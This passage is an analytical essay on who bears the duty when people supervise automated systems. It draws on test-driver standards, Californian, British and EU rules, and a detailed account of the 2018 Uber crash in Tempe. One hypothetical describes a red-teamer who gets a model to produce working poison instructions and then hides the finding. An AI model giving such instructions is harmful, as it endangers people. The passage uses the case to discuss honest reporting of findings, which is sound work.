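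Comparing two drivers helps show which duties a person can add by accepting the task of supervision. Suppose an employed tester and a private owner drive identical Level 2 cars down the same street, with the same software, training and warnings, and a cyclist swerves in front of each car. The two cyclists seem to have equally strong claims to their driver's attention, especially since the owner also took on the task of supervising by switching the system on.

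The owner's and tester's duties differ after the near miss. The owner may go home, never use the feature again and tell nobody. If the tester does the same, engineers will treat the journey as evidence that the software works, and may release it to thousands of people. Accepting the job therefore adds a good deal to the duties to report problems and to keep one's skills current as the software changes, but little to the duty to pay attention when both people have to watch the road anyway.

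The comparison is different at Level 4, where a passenger in a finished car may sleep but the safety driver in a prototype has to watch constantly. Only the safety driver has a duty to pay attention, so the role view is most convincing here.

### How the industry defines and selects test drivers

SAE first published J3018, its guidance on road testing, in 2015. According to Gardner Web's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*, that version largely left out backup drivers, who came under closer scrutiny after the Uber crash in Tempe. SAE's 2019 revision defines a fallback test driver as someone "specially trained and skilled in supervising" prototype automated vehicles in traffic.

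The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019) reproduces this definition, along with SAE's note that a test driver is not a "fallback-ready user", a term SAE reserves for a person using a Level 3 feature. That user can depend on the system to request a takeover. A test driver has to anticipate failures and control the vehicle when they occur, even without a warning, and is there partly because the system may never make that request.

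Companies do not always distinguish between the terms. Uber's (2025) safety guidelines for companies that offer automated vehicles through its platform put "vehicle operator" and "fallback-ready user" under one heading, although the practices listed there mostly concern trained people monitoring vehicles under development. In the 2020 revision of its definition, SAE International excluded people who supervise a prototype remotely, saying that too little was known about such testing to give even preliminary guidance.

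The consortium wants companies to select test drivers who have held a licence for at least three years and have no serious moving violations in the three years before they apply. Candidates take a basic driving assessment and a drug test covering at least five types of drug. The company also checks at least the last three years of their criminal record, and a felony in that period disqualifies them.

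The company then uses interviews and questionnaires to check whether candidates have a "safety mindset", and assesses their demeanour, motivation and communication skills. It wants people who are interested in new technology but "not naively confident" about how well it performs, who expect it to fail, and who stay watchful after a run of successful trips.

Car buyers don't take a test like this, so a driver who has passed it has less excuse than an owner for trusting the software too much. But the company designed the test and decided who passed, so it shares the blame if it hires someone who is plainly overconfident.

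The limits on shifts are looser. The consortium suggests a baseline of a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving, which companies should adjust for the difficulty of the roads, the maturity of the system and the driver's recent rest. Drivers should also feel able to take a break whenever they need one. Each company must have a written policy on maximum hours in a day, but it can choose which federal rules to adapt, such as the limits of eight or nine hours' flight time for pilots, 10 hours' driving for bus drivers and 12 hours for railway staff. A company could therefore follow the best practice and still let drivers supervise for much longer in a day than another company would.

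The driver's personal obligations are more definite. A test driver may not use a personal phone, eat, smoke or wear headphones in the moving vehicle, and must tell the company about any medical condition or driving offence that could affect the work. The consortium describes safe operation as the driver's "sole responsibility", which should protect the driver from being given other tasks. Companies can choose whether to adopt these rules.

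### Test drivers under Californian and British rules

California gives similar expectations legal force. The California DMV announced the adoption of revised regulations on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), with some provisions effective immediately and others later. Under the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a test driver sits in the driver's seat, monitors the road, supervises the software and can take over immediately. The driver must know the system's limitations and obey traffic law even while the software is driving, except where safety requires otherwise.

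The same regulations define an "end user" as a registered owner or lessee who is not the manufacturer. The California DMV added this term to distinguish the manufacturer's responsibilities from those of owners and lessees, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Passengers are a separate category and have no part in operating the vehicle.

California requires each test driver of an automated car to have an individual permit. Applicants must have held a valid licence for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault accident that injured or killed anyone. They must also not have been convicted of driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs in the previous ten years. Someone convicted nine years ago could not test an automated car, though these rules would not stop them from owning one.

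A manufacturer generally has to complete 50,000 automated miles with test drivers for ordinary-sized vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, before it can apply to test without them. Under these regulations, the human supervisor is therefore a safeguard for the period when the system is least proven, as the role view implies the supervisor should be.

California's rules for remote staff fit the control view better. The state requires a permit for remote drivers, who can steer and brake, but not for remote assistants, who only advise the vehicle. The department had planned to require permits for both. It dropped the requirement for assistants after companies pointed out that they do not perform the driving task, and also to spare employers the burden of obtaining permits for a changing workforce. Both groups do paid work during tests, so the permit requirement depends on whether a person can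 control the vehicle.

California has also changed how it counts takeovers. Companies used to report every time a driver switched the automation off, even as a precaution. They now report only takeovers prompted by a failure in the system's ability to drive reliably. This removes one reason for a company to discourage drivers from taking over early.

Britain relies on a non-statutory code of practice for self-driving trials with safety drivers. The code remains in place alongside a new scheme for vehicles without them, according to Burges Salmon's *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and automated passenger service pilot guidance*. The November 2023 version of the Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* makes the safety driver responsible for the vehicle's safe operation "at all times", in both manual and automated driving. The driver needs the right category of licence, a full view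 of the road and a thorough understanding of the system. Under the code, drivers should also keep looking where a normal driver would look, so as not to distract other road users.

Users of finished vehicles will sometimes have a much lighter burden, because the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the "user-in-charge" of an authorised self-driving car from prosecution for most faults in how the car drives itself.

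The government revised the trialling code on 24 June 2026. According to the update note for the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), the aim was to "simplify and clarify safety driver requirements". The exact duties may therefore differ from those of 2023, but the basic requirement for a safety driver remains.

### Overseers in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mainly regulates providers, who put AI systems on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally. Many of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses loan applications. Cars fall mostly under separate vehicle laws, so the Act has little direct effect on safety drivers.

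Article 60 of the 2024 text covers tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a regulator's supervised testing scheme. The provider needs an approved plan and, with some exceptions for law enforcement, the informed consent of the people it tests the system on. The provider and deployer must oversee the test through suitably qualified people with the capacity, training and authority to do so. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These conditions closely match the role view's argument, except that the people exposed to the test have usually agreed to it.

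Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies once a system is in use. A deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the support they need. Under the Act, a recruiter who helps a developer try out an unreleased ranking tool needs roughly the same qualifications as one who uses the finished product at work. A person who uses AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity has none of a deployer's duties.

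The law therefore distinguishes professional from personal use more sharply than it distinguishes testing from ordinary operation. This supports the idea that a job can bring duties, but gives little support to the idea that testing jobs are special.

Article 4 concerns AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI with an understanding of its risks. The 2024 version required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff and others operating AI on their behalf had enough of it, but placed no duty on individual workers. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported in May that negotiators had provisionally softened "ensure" to "take measures to support". Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force* (2026) still classes literacy as a requirement on organisations.

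The amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Its main effect on overseers is to delay the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 26. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, these rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

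Article 60 is in a different chapter, on support for innovation, and follows the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. On paper, a company running a real-world test must already provide qualified overseers, while a company using the finished system has at least another year to do so. For now, EU law requires more of those who organise tests, which is broadly consistent with the role view. However, this difference arose because technical standards for high-risk systems were late, not because legislators thought testers owed more than other professionals.

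### What the EU code asks of evaluators

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about evaluators. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, asks developers who sign to form evaluation teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger in question. Suitable qualifications include a doctorate or equivalent experience, having designed a widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field.

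Signatories should also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched properly and found nobody suitable. As with safety drivers, the developer has to choose competent people and cannot simply blame them for lacking skills.

The code comes closest to setting personal duties in its rules for independent evaluators who study a model after release. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing weaknesses and do not deliberately disrupt the service without permission, misuse confidential user data, create a serious danger to the public or use their findings as a threat.

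These conditions apply whether or not the evaluator is paid. They resemble the commitments that advocates of a safe harbour want from unpaid researchers, and they apply because the evaluator has access and has accepted them. The code also has limited legal weight. The European Commission presents it as a practical way to comply, according to the European Parliament's timeline, but only formal harmonised standards create a legal presumption that a developer has complied. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

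### The objection that the rules bind companies

An opponent of the role view can accept that all these rules treat supervision as a distinct role and still deny that they support the view. The rules mostly govern whom companies employ as supervisors and how companies prepare them, and seldom address what supervisors personally owe.

| Rules | Who has to comply | What the individual supervisor must do |
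|---|---|---|
| Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium | The testing organisation, voluntarily | Follow conduct rules and report changes that affect fitness to drive |
| California DMV | The manufacturer, which must also show it can pay $5 million in damages | Hold an individual permit and obey traffic law in both driving modes |
| Department for Transport | The trial organiser, with the code as guidance | Hold the right licence, obey traffic law and keep the vehicle safe |
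| EU AI Act, Articles 4, 26 and 60 | Providers and deployers | Nothing directly |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Meet the conditions for protection from retaliation |

California's wording is typical. Its central provisions begin by forbidding a manufacturer to test unless its drivers meet the requirements, and they require the manufacturer to immediately remove a driver who no longer qualifies. Uber's guidelines likewise leave "ultimate responsibility" with the company that submits a safety plan, even if it hands operations to a contractor.

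Defenders of the role view can fairly reply that who a rule is addressed to is a poor guide to who has the moral duty. A law that requires hospitals to employ qualified surgeons does not imply that surgeons owe nothing to patients. Regulators deal with companies because companies keep records, carry insurance and can change how hundreds of people work.

This reply defends the role view but does not prove it, because rules addressed to companies are as compatible with the employer view as with strict personal duties. The rules do show that regulators and industry bodies expect a test driver to have abilities and habits that they do not demand of a user. The stricter claim, that the driver should personally answer for a failure, needs support from the argument about acceptance and reliance.

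The British code shows how the two kinds of responsibility can overlap. It makes the safety driver responsible for safe operation at all times, yet says responsibility for running a safe trial "always rests" with the organisers. These statements conflict only if giving one party more responsibility leaves less for the other. A driver can be at fault for looking at a phone while the organiser is also at fault for scheduling a ten-hour shift. Failing to follow the code may count in legal proceedings, but following it does not guarantee protection from liability.

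### The objection that nobody could do the job as described

A person cannot have a duty to do something impossible, even under a contract. If a developer hired someone to read every conversation a popular chatbot held in a day, the employee would not be at fault for missing most of them. Safety drivers may be in a similar position if, as research on sustained attention suggests, people watch poorly when a system seldom fails.

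The consortium acknowledges in its best practice that test drivers have to stay vigilant for longer as the technology improves and failures become rarer. A better system therefore makes the supervisor's task harder, though the job description may stay the same. The consortium does not rely only on a driver's promise to pay attention. It also recommends breaks, driver monitoring and, in early testing, a second person in the vehicle.

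The role view can withstand the objection if it requires only a reasonable effort from supervisors. Taken literally, the British requirement to ensure safe operation at all times is impossible to meet, because some failures leave no time to react. But a driver can make a reasonable effort, for example by putting a phone away, arriving sober, taking the breaks on offer and saying when concentration is slipping.

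Accepting the job still matters under this weaker version. Someone who takes a supervisory job knowing they cannot do it, perhaps because of an untreated sleep disorder, wrongs the people who depend on them even before any harm occurs. But most supervisors learn how hard the task is only after they start, if at all, whereas the developer can consult the research and compare the records of all its drivers.

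The argument from reliance also applies to the developer, which exposes bystanders to an unproven car on the assumption that a human will catch its mistakes. If the driver's shifts make that unrealistic, the developer has put the car on the road without good reason to believe that anyone could perform the task the driver accepted.

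## The view that the duty lies mainly with the employer

The Tempe crash of March 2018 is the best-documented case for the employer view, but it is a hard one because the safety driver had broken a clear rule. Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down.

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates crashes to prevent others. The NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages, but its findings show in unusual detail what the driver and the company each did.

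### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software. It was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route, and the software had been driving for 19 minutes.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Holds the car at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
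| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control when the driver steers | Turns the wheel |
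| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The software detected Herzberg more than four seconds before it recognised the danger. The delay arose because it discarded an object's history whenever it reclassified the object, so each time it reclassified Herzberg, it lost the record of her steady movement across the road. Uber had also not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, though its own drivers routinely encountered people doing so.

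Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software held off braking while it checked the hazard and gave the driver a chance to take over, but it did not alert the driver when the delay began. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. If a crash was unavoidable, as it was by then, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gently, even though harder braking might have made the impact less severe.

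The NTSB accepted that a pause before braking might be technically reasonable in an experimental system. But it found that designing the system not to brake when braking could only reduce the severity of a crash had made testing more dangerous. The design relied on the driver to notice the emergency unaided, since the alert came only a fifth of a second before impact.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham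 Research, a British testing organisation, reproduced the crash with a dummy on a closed course, and the standard car either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

### What the driver did

Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car spent moving on public roads before the crash. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, on the stretch of road where Herzberg later died. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

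The driver's personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the journey. She told investigators that the phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet that drivers used to record events. The tablet's data showed no alerts or input near the time of the crash, and the cabin camera had filmed her putting a phone in the console before she set off. The phone was then out of the camera's view, so the conclusion that she was watching it depends on the direction of her gaze and the streaming records, which together are strong evidence.

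An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The car was coming out of a bend when the radar detected Herzberg, and the NTSB acknowledged that even a careful driver might not have been looking at that part of the road yet. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the road was straight and Herzberg was in view. Based on both moments, the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and begin to respond.

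Vasquez had few of the usual excuses. She had completed three weeks of training, which included motorised dummies stepping into the road, and had supervised the car on this route 73 times. The NTSB found no sign of fatigue or intoxication. She also knew that phones were banned. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report*, a trainer went through the ban with her, and posters beside the drivers' lounge repeated it.

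### What the company had decided

Uber had made several choices that left the test heavily dependent on one person. When Vasquez joined in 2017, each car carried two people, one ready to take over and the other recording events on a laptop. That autumn Uber gave both jobs to the driver. The company said that a new tablet had made recording simpler and that the change let it run more cars. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reported that some employees heard the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles, though Uber denied that cost was a factor.

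The change removed a second observer and required the remaining driver to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet. It also removed a witness, and few people would watch a television show at work beside a colleague whose job was to help keep the car safe.

Uber could still have watched its drivers by camera, but managers rarely reviewed the cabin video, and usually only after someone reported a possible offence. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber's disciplinary policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a test vehicle, but it dismissed only nine of them and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez, who had received a bonus for her performance in late 2017.

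Those 18 cases are perhaps the best evidence for the employer view. A single driver knows about her own lapses and perhaps a friend's, whereas Uber knew that rare checks regularly caught offenders, which should have suggested that many more were going unnoticed. It had enough information to conclude that a rule and a poster were not working.

Uber's self-driving division had a technical team for system safety but no operational safety division and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also did that job, with no experience in safety management. The division had no fatigue policy beyond a memo reminding supervisors that tired drivers could go home without punishment. Drivers could spend up to ten hours at the wheel, and Vasquez's regular shift ran from 4 p.m. to 2.30 a.m. Fatigue played no part in the crash, so the lack of a policy reflects how Uber managed risk generally but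 does not help to explain Herzberg's death.

Some people at Uber had seen the danger. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the drivers, told Wired that colleagues in his department were very uneasy about putting drivers in the cars alone. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers to complain that some drivers seemed poorly trained and that the cars had been damaged nearly every other day in February. He urged the company to put a second person back in the cars and cut the size of the fleet. Uber had little time to reorganise its testing programme before the crash, but it could have grounded some cars at once.

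### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing its drivers ineffectively, and doing too little to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails. It traced these failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department.

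The agency does not assign blame, so this does not rank Vasquez as more at fault than Uber. Only two of the agency's 19 findings concern Vasquez's inattention, while 11 concern Uber's technology, management or later reforms.

Visual Expert, a website on human factors, argues that the NTSB's conclusion contradicts its own analysis. The agency explained at length that people are bad at supervising automation, then named the supervisor's failure as the cause. The criticism has some force, because the NTSB itself described prolonged distraction as a "typical effect of automation complacency", and it is odd to call a typical effect the main cause while treating the conditions that produced it as secondary. But complacency explains a wandering gaze better than it explains a decision to stream a television show. Vasquez may have grown complacent over 73 trips, but she started the show at 9.16 p.m.,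 shortly before the car reached a public road, so that evening's drive had not lulled her into it.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, argued in a separate statement that Uber's managers had grown complacent too and had stopped using a second person because the tests were going well. This supports placing the duty mainly on the employer, because the managers had time to reconsider their decision and did not have to do so while staying alert in a moving car.

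Arizona's role complicates the division of duty between driver and employer. The state did not require companies to apply before testing with a human in the car, and it still had no such requirement when the NTSB reported 20 months after the crash. *The Wild, Wild West*, a 2019 law review note by DeArman, proposed that the legislature create a task force with the power to regulate these companies. If the duty belongs to whoever sets the conditions of a test, a state that invites companies to test on its roads and requires almost nothing of them must bear some of it.

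### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in Pittsburgh in December 2018 under very different conditions.

| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Monitoring of the driver | Cabin video that managers rarely reviewed | Live monitoring, with a chime for the driver and a report to a supervisor |
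| Driving time | Up to 10 hours, with a break after at most 4.5 | Up to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off while Uber's software drove | On |
| Uber's emergency braking | One-second delay, and no hard braking just to soften a crash | No delay, and hard braking even if a crash is unavoidable |
| Maximum speed | 45 mph | 25 mph, on a one-mile loop |
| Responsibility for safety | Head of operations | A separate safety department |

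Uber's improvements after the crash are not an admission that it was negligent before, because companies learn from crashes and some of the changes took real engineering. Uber had to move its radars to another frequency and work with Volvo on how the brakes should handle competing commands. But Uber already knew it could put a second person in the car, because it had done so until about five months before the crash. The cars also already had cameras, and a manager could have watched the recordings without waiting for a better system.

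Live monitoring might well have saved Herzberg. The new system sounds a chime when a driver looks away for several seconds, so it would almost certainly have sounded when Vasquez looked away for 26.5 seconds, more than 23 minutes before the crash. It is less certain that a supervisor would have seen the report and called her in time, but Vasquez would have known that a supervisor might call.

Pennsylvania published testing guidance four months after the crash, and state officials told the NTSB that Uber's conduct had significantly influenced it. Under the guidance, companies testing above 25 mph were expected to put a second person in the front of the car or give a lone driver enhanced training. In 2019, all the companies testing in the state used two people.

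### Who paid and who faced charges

Prosecutors announced in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, which could have brought four to eight years in prison. She was the only person charged. Street safety advocates objected that the case ignored her employer and the car's designers, according to Streetsblog's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020).

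Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, so the case never went to trial. She received three years of supervised probation (BusinessLIVE, *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). The county attorney, Rachel Mitchell, said that Vasquez had been responsible for operating a vehicle that killed a woman, and that the sentence reflected mitigating and aggravating factors.

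The employee was the only defendant in the criminal case, but Uber faced other consequences. Ten days after the crash, it reached a settlement with Herzberg's husband and daughter, which the daughter put in the low millions of dollars. It later settled with Herzberg's parents and son. Arizona suspended the company's tests, and Uber closed its Tempe operation.

It made sense for Uber to pay, because its drivers earned about $20 to $24 an hour and could not have compensated a bereaved family. The company also profited from the testing programme and could have made it safer. The difference in criminal treatment is harder to defend, though it is easy to explain. A prosecutor could show a jury one video of Vasquez looking down, whereas the case against Uber would have depended on a series of decisions by engineers and managers, each of whom may have been responsible for only part of the risk.

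Early on, an Uber manager told the lead detective in a recorded call that he feared Vasquez would take too much of the blame. He also said the company had ignored risks in its hurry to put cars on the road. Wired found little sign that the call affected the case.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish gives a more general account of why people like Vasquez are blamed. She defines a moral crumple zone as a case where people misattribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

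When automation takes over most of the work but an organisation leaves a human formally in charge, the human gets less practice and less information than before. When the automation cannot handle a situation, the human has to take over suddenly, often with a few seconds to work out what is wrong. If the takeover fails, investigators and journalists find a person who could in theory have prevented the accident, and they give less attention to the designers and managers who created these conditions.

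Elish's clearest example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated aircraft, and now had to fly by hand amid a confusing series of alarms. They pulled the nose up when they should have lowered it. American news reports focused on their errors, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other aircraft.

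Some operators escape unfair blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. Technicians had delivered the doses, but the screen had wrongly shown that the machine had not fired. By the time the accidents became public, the manufacturer had already been found responsible after months of inquiry. Elish infers that operators are most at risk of unfair blame after a sudden, widely publicised accident in which they appear to have had a chance to act.

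The Tempe crash fits that pattern. Elish describes how media coverage turned to the safety driver soon after police released the cabin video. The police chief had already told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, but had not ruled out charges against the driver. Elish wrote before the driver was indicted, an outcome that closely matched her expectations.

But the crash is a poor example of someone taking the blame for events beyond her control. Vasquez had almost no say over how Uber ran the test, but in the last four seconds she had more control over the car than anyone else. She had an unobstructed view and a working brake, and her job was largely to watch the road and brake when necessary. It was fair to blame her for looking away, though not to treat that as the whole explanation. Elish's definition much better fits the Chinese safety drivers who lost points on their licences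 for offences caused by the software alone. It would also better fit a driver who was watching the road, braked as soon as Herzberg came into view, and still hit her.

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, so her argument cannot show that Arizona should not have prosecuted Vasquez. But she identifies a danger in prosecuting only the operator, because the public may then feel that justice has been done and lose interest in the company. This happened only in part after the Tempe crash, because the NTSB examined Uber's management closely and published its findings.

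### A driver's duty for the manufacturer

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, have proposed a legal rule that would move much of the burden to companies. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they suggest that legislatures recognise a "computer driver" that must meet the same standard of care as a human one. The manufacturer would be liable for negligence if a court found that the car had not driven as a reasonably careful person would have.

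Widen and Koopman's rule would help injured people because they would not have to prove that the software was defective. A product liability claim may require expensive experts to study the code and suggest a better design. Under the rule, it would be enough to show that the car ran a red light or failed to slow for a pedestrian, whatever the reason.

Uber's software would probably have failed this test. A careful person who saw something moving across the road ahead would slow down, even if they could not tell whether it was a bicycle or a car. The software kept the car going at about 44 mph for roughly four seconds. In this case the duty should fall on Uber, which developed the driving system, not on Volvo, which built the car.

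Uber could reply that the software was never meant to drive alone, and that the standard should apply to software and safety driver together. This would make little difference to compensation, since employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work. When Herzberg's daughter unsuccessfully sued Arizona, the state made the ordinary argument that Uber was liable for Vasquez's conduct. Widen and Koopman's proposal would therefore matter more to someone injured by a privately owned car, where no employer is liable for the driver.

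The proposal concerns civil negligence, and shifting that liability to a company does not imply that a safety driver has no duties. Widen and Koopman discuss criminal charges separately in *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, published in JURIST. They write that the decisions to prosecute Vasquez and the owner of a Tesla ignored "the very real problem of automation complacency as an excuse", although complacency may have led to lighter sentences. They leave open whether a manufacturer should face criminal liability when the human does not.

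### Whether the employer's fault cancels the driver's

At Tempe, as under the British trialling code, more responsibility for one party did not mean less for the other. Herzberg would probably have survived if Vasquez had watched the road or if Uber had left Volvo's braking on, even if the other party had done nothing differently. Because each had its own chance to prevent the death, neither can use the other's failure as an excuse.

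A bank that never audits its cashiers makes theft easy, and customers who lose money can reasonably be angry with the bank, but a cashier who steals is still a thief. Similarly, Uber could have predicted that drivers would misuse their phones, which increases its fault without reducing that of the driver who did it. Vasquez chose to stream a show, and nobody at Uber had asked her to do it or made it hard for her to avoid.

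An employer's conduct can excuse a driver when it causes the lapse more directly. If Vasquez had hit Herzberg while looking at the tablet to record an event, as Uber required, most of the fault would have been Uber's. A driver who nodded off in the tenth hour of a shift would also have a reasonable excuse, unless they had concealed that they were unfit to drive. The employer view is convincing when a conscientious person doing the job as instructed could easily have made the same mistake.

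The employer view is also right about prevention, since Uber dismissed drivers for using their phones and others kept doing it. Flavio Beltran designed the poster warning drivers not to use their phones, and later lost his job for photographing an aircraft's trail from a test car. Adam Caplinger, a driver in Pittsburgh, reported himself for taking a photo at a red light on his first day alone. Managers then showed him video of him typing while the car moved, which he did not remember doing. Both men told Wired they would not have taken the pictures with a second person in the car. They have an interest in saying so, but Caplinger's surprise at the video suggests that resolve alone was not enough.

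Beltran did not think this excused Vasquez. When asked whether his own lapse had been similar, he said hers was "like going above and beyond not doing your job". Several other former colleagues also blamed her. They had worked under the same conditions, and many took pride in preventing crashes.

The employer should carry most of the duty in the sense that it has more to do. It has to choose safe software and routes, staff the cars properly, check that drivers are paying attention and act on what it finds. The driver's duties are fewer and simpler, but the employer cannot perform them for her. Vasquez's sentence was perhaps about right for what she did. It is much harder to justify the fact that nobody at Uber had to answer in court for the company's decisions.

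### A red-teamer who hides a finding

The employer view applies less readily to a red-teamer who hides a dangerous result. Suppose she gets a model to give working instructions for making a poison, but leaves this out of her report because reporting it would delay a release her manager is keen on. She understood the problem and deliberately hid it, so her omission can't be attributed to a lapse of attention.

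The red-teamer's concealment also defeats other people's precautions, which Vasquez's inattention did not. Volvo's braking system, had it been on, could have stopped the car whether or not Vasquez was looking. But a release committee cannot fix a weakness it has never heard of. Until somebody else finds the weakness, only the red-teamer can get the fix started, so her employer cannot take over a duty that depends on what only she knows.

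The developer could still have made concealment harder by logging every test conversation, reading a sample of the sessions in which the red-teamer reported finding nothing, and giving the same task to a second red-teamer. Skipping these checks would resemble Uber's failure to review its cabin video. As at Tempe, the developer would then also be at fault, but this would not excuse the red-teamer.

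The employer view would be much more persuasive if she had missed the weakness because she had too little time or access, as some outside evaluators do.

The manager might also have told her to leave the result out. In that case the manager is at least as much at fault as she is, because the manager has more power over the release and now knows about the danger. How much she is at fault depends on what else she could have done and what she would have lost by doing it. If she recorded the result internally, objected and lost the argument, she has done much of what can reasonably be expected of someone in her job. If she signed a report saying that she had found nothing, she has deceived everyone who relies on it, and the manager's instruction only partly excuses her.

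## The view that duty depends on control, not on pay

A paid red-teamer who hides a finding would do the same wrong as a volunteer who hides one. The control view applies this reasoning to everyone who handles an AI system, holding that their duties depend on what they could foresee and prevent.

The case for this view starts with the people at risk. A pedestrian cannot tell whether the person behind the wheel of an automated car is working or running an errand, and being hit is just as bad either way. If the pedestrian is entitled to expect that person to be watching, it would be strange for the entitlement to shrink because the person is unpaid. Ordinary traffic law works roughly this way, since couriers and commuters alike have to stop at red lights.

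Foresight and control can each limit a duty. A driver who knows that the software misreads a particular junction should switch it off beforehand, but a driver meeting the fault for the first time has no reason to. Tesla's monitors in Austin, who could halt the car but not steer it, had a duty to other road users to press the switch quickly, but nobody could fairly blame them for failing to swerve. On the control view, an unpaid person can have a greater duty than a paid one. An owner who has commuted through a junction for a year may know better how the car behaves there than a safety driver does on the first morning after a software update.

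A lack of control does not always excuse a person. A drunk motorist may be unable to brake in time but can still be responsible, having chosen to drink before driving. Philosophers call this reasoning "tracing" because it traces responsibility back to an earlier time when the person had a real choice. It matters for supervisors because their distraction or drowsiness often begins with an earlier decision.

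### Owners who do a safety driver's job

Uber designed its Tempe test car for Level 4 automation, while Tesla describes Autopilot as Level 2. On the road, both needed a human to watch constantly and step in to prevent an accident. Widen and Koopman make this comparison in JURIST, and it is the best evidence for the control view's claim that the job title matters less than the task.

Car owners supervise driving software without the screening, scheduled breaks and second observer that the industry recommends for test drivers. They need only a driving licence and the money to buy the car, and nobody limits their hours or reviews video of their faces afterwards. Tesla uses software to check that drivers are paying attention, but Fortune (2023) reported a recall of more than 2 million vehicles to fix a defective version. No company employs nearly that many safety drivers, so most people who supervise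 imperfect driving software are probably unpaid.

Under the control view, these owners must watch the road as carefully as a safety driver while the software is driving, but that does not make them unpaid testers. Although they do come across faults that the engineers missed, they have no test plan, and no engineer is waiting for their report before deciding whether the software is safe. Unlike many safety drivers, an owner can also choose when to use the software. A safety driver assigned to test left turns across traffic has to let the car attempt them or argue with a manager, whereas an owner who distrusts the software at left turns can take over for those turns.

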